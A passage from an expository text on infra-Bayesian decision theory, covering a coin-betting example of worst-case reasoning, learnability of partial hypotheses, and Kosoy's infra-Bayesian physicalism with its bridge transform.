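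This can prevent the losses of the Bayesian learner that considered only coins with a 1/3 or 2/3 chance of heads when the real coin was fair. A correct bet on heads or tails paid 1, and declining to bet paid 0.55. Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent's only hypothesis is that the chance of heads at each toss is between 1/3 and 2/3. Betting on heads or on tails then has a worst-case value of 1/3, and betting at random has a value of 1/2, so the agent always declines. This is the best choice for a fair coin.

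The truth need only fit one of the agent's partial hypotheses, so the agent can learn something about a world too large or too complex for it to describe. When the hypotheses are learnable, its average reward eventually comes close to what the true hypothesis guarantees in its worst case, which may be much less than it could have earned. If the coin actually lands heads two times in three, an agent with only the broad hypothesis keeps declining to bet and forgoes about 0.12 per toss. Hypotheses also aren't learnable if they allow fatal mistakes that the agent has no way to anticipate, so the anvil remains a problem.

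Ordinary infra-Bayesianism still separates the agent from its environment. Kosoy's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021) removes that separation in what it calls a formal theory of naturalized induction. Its hypotheses describe the physical world together with the outputs of programs, which the agent may not know in advance. An operation called the bridge transform determines which programs a given world runs. The agent finds itself by looking for worlds that run its own source code, so its hypotheses need no fixed input and output channels.

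The theory defines what such an agent should believe and prefer, but it gives no practical algorithm. It also restricts the agent's goals. Roughly, the agent can never prefer that a program not run, so it cannot treat a painful experience as worse than no experience.
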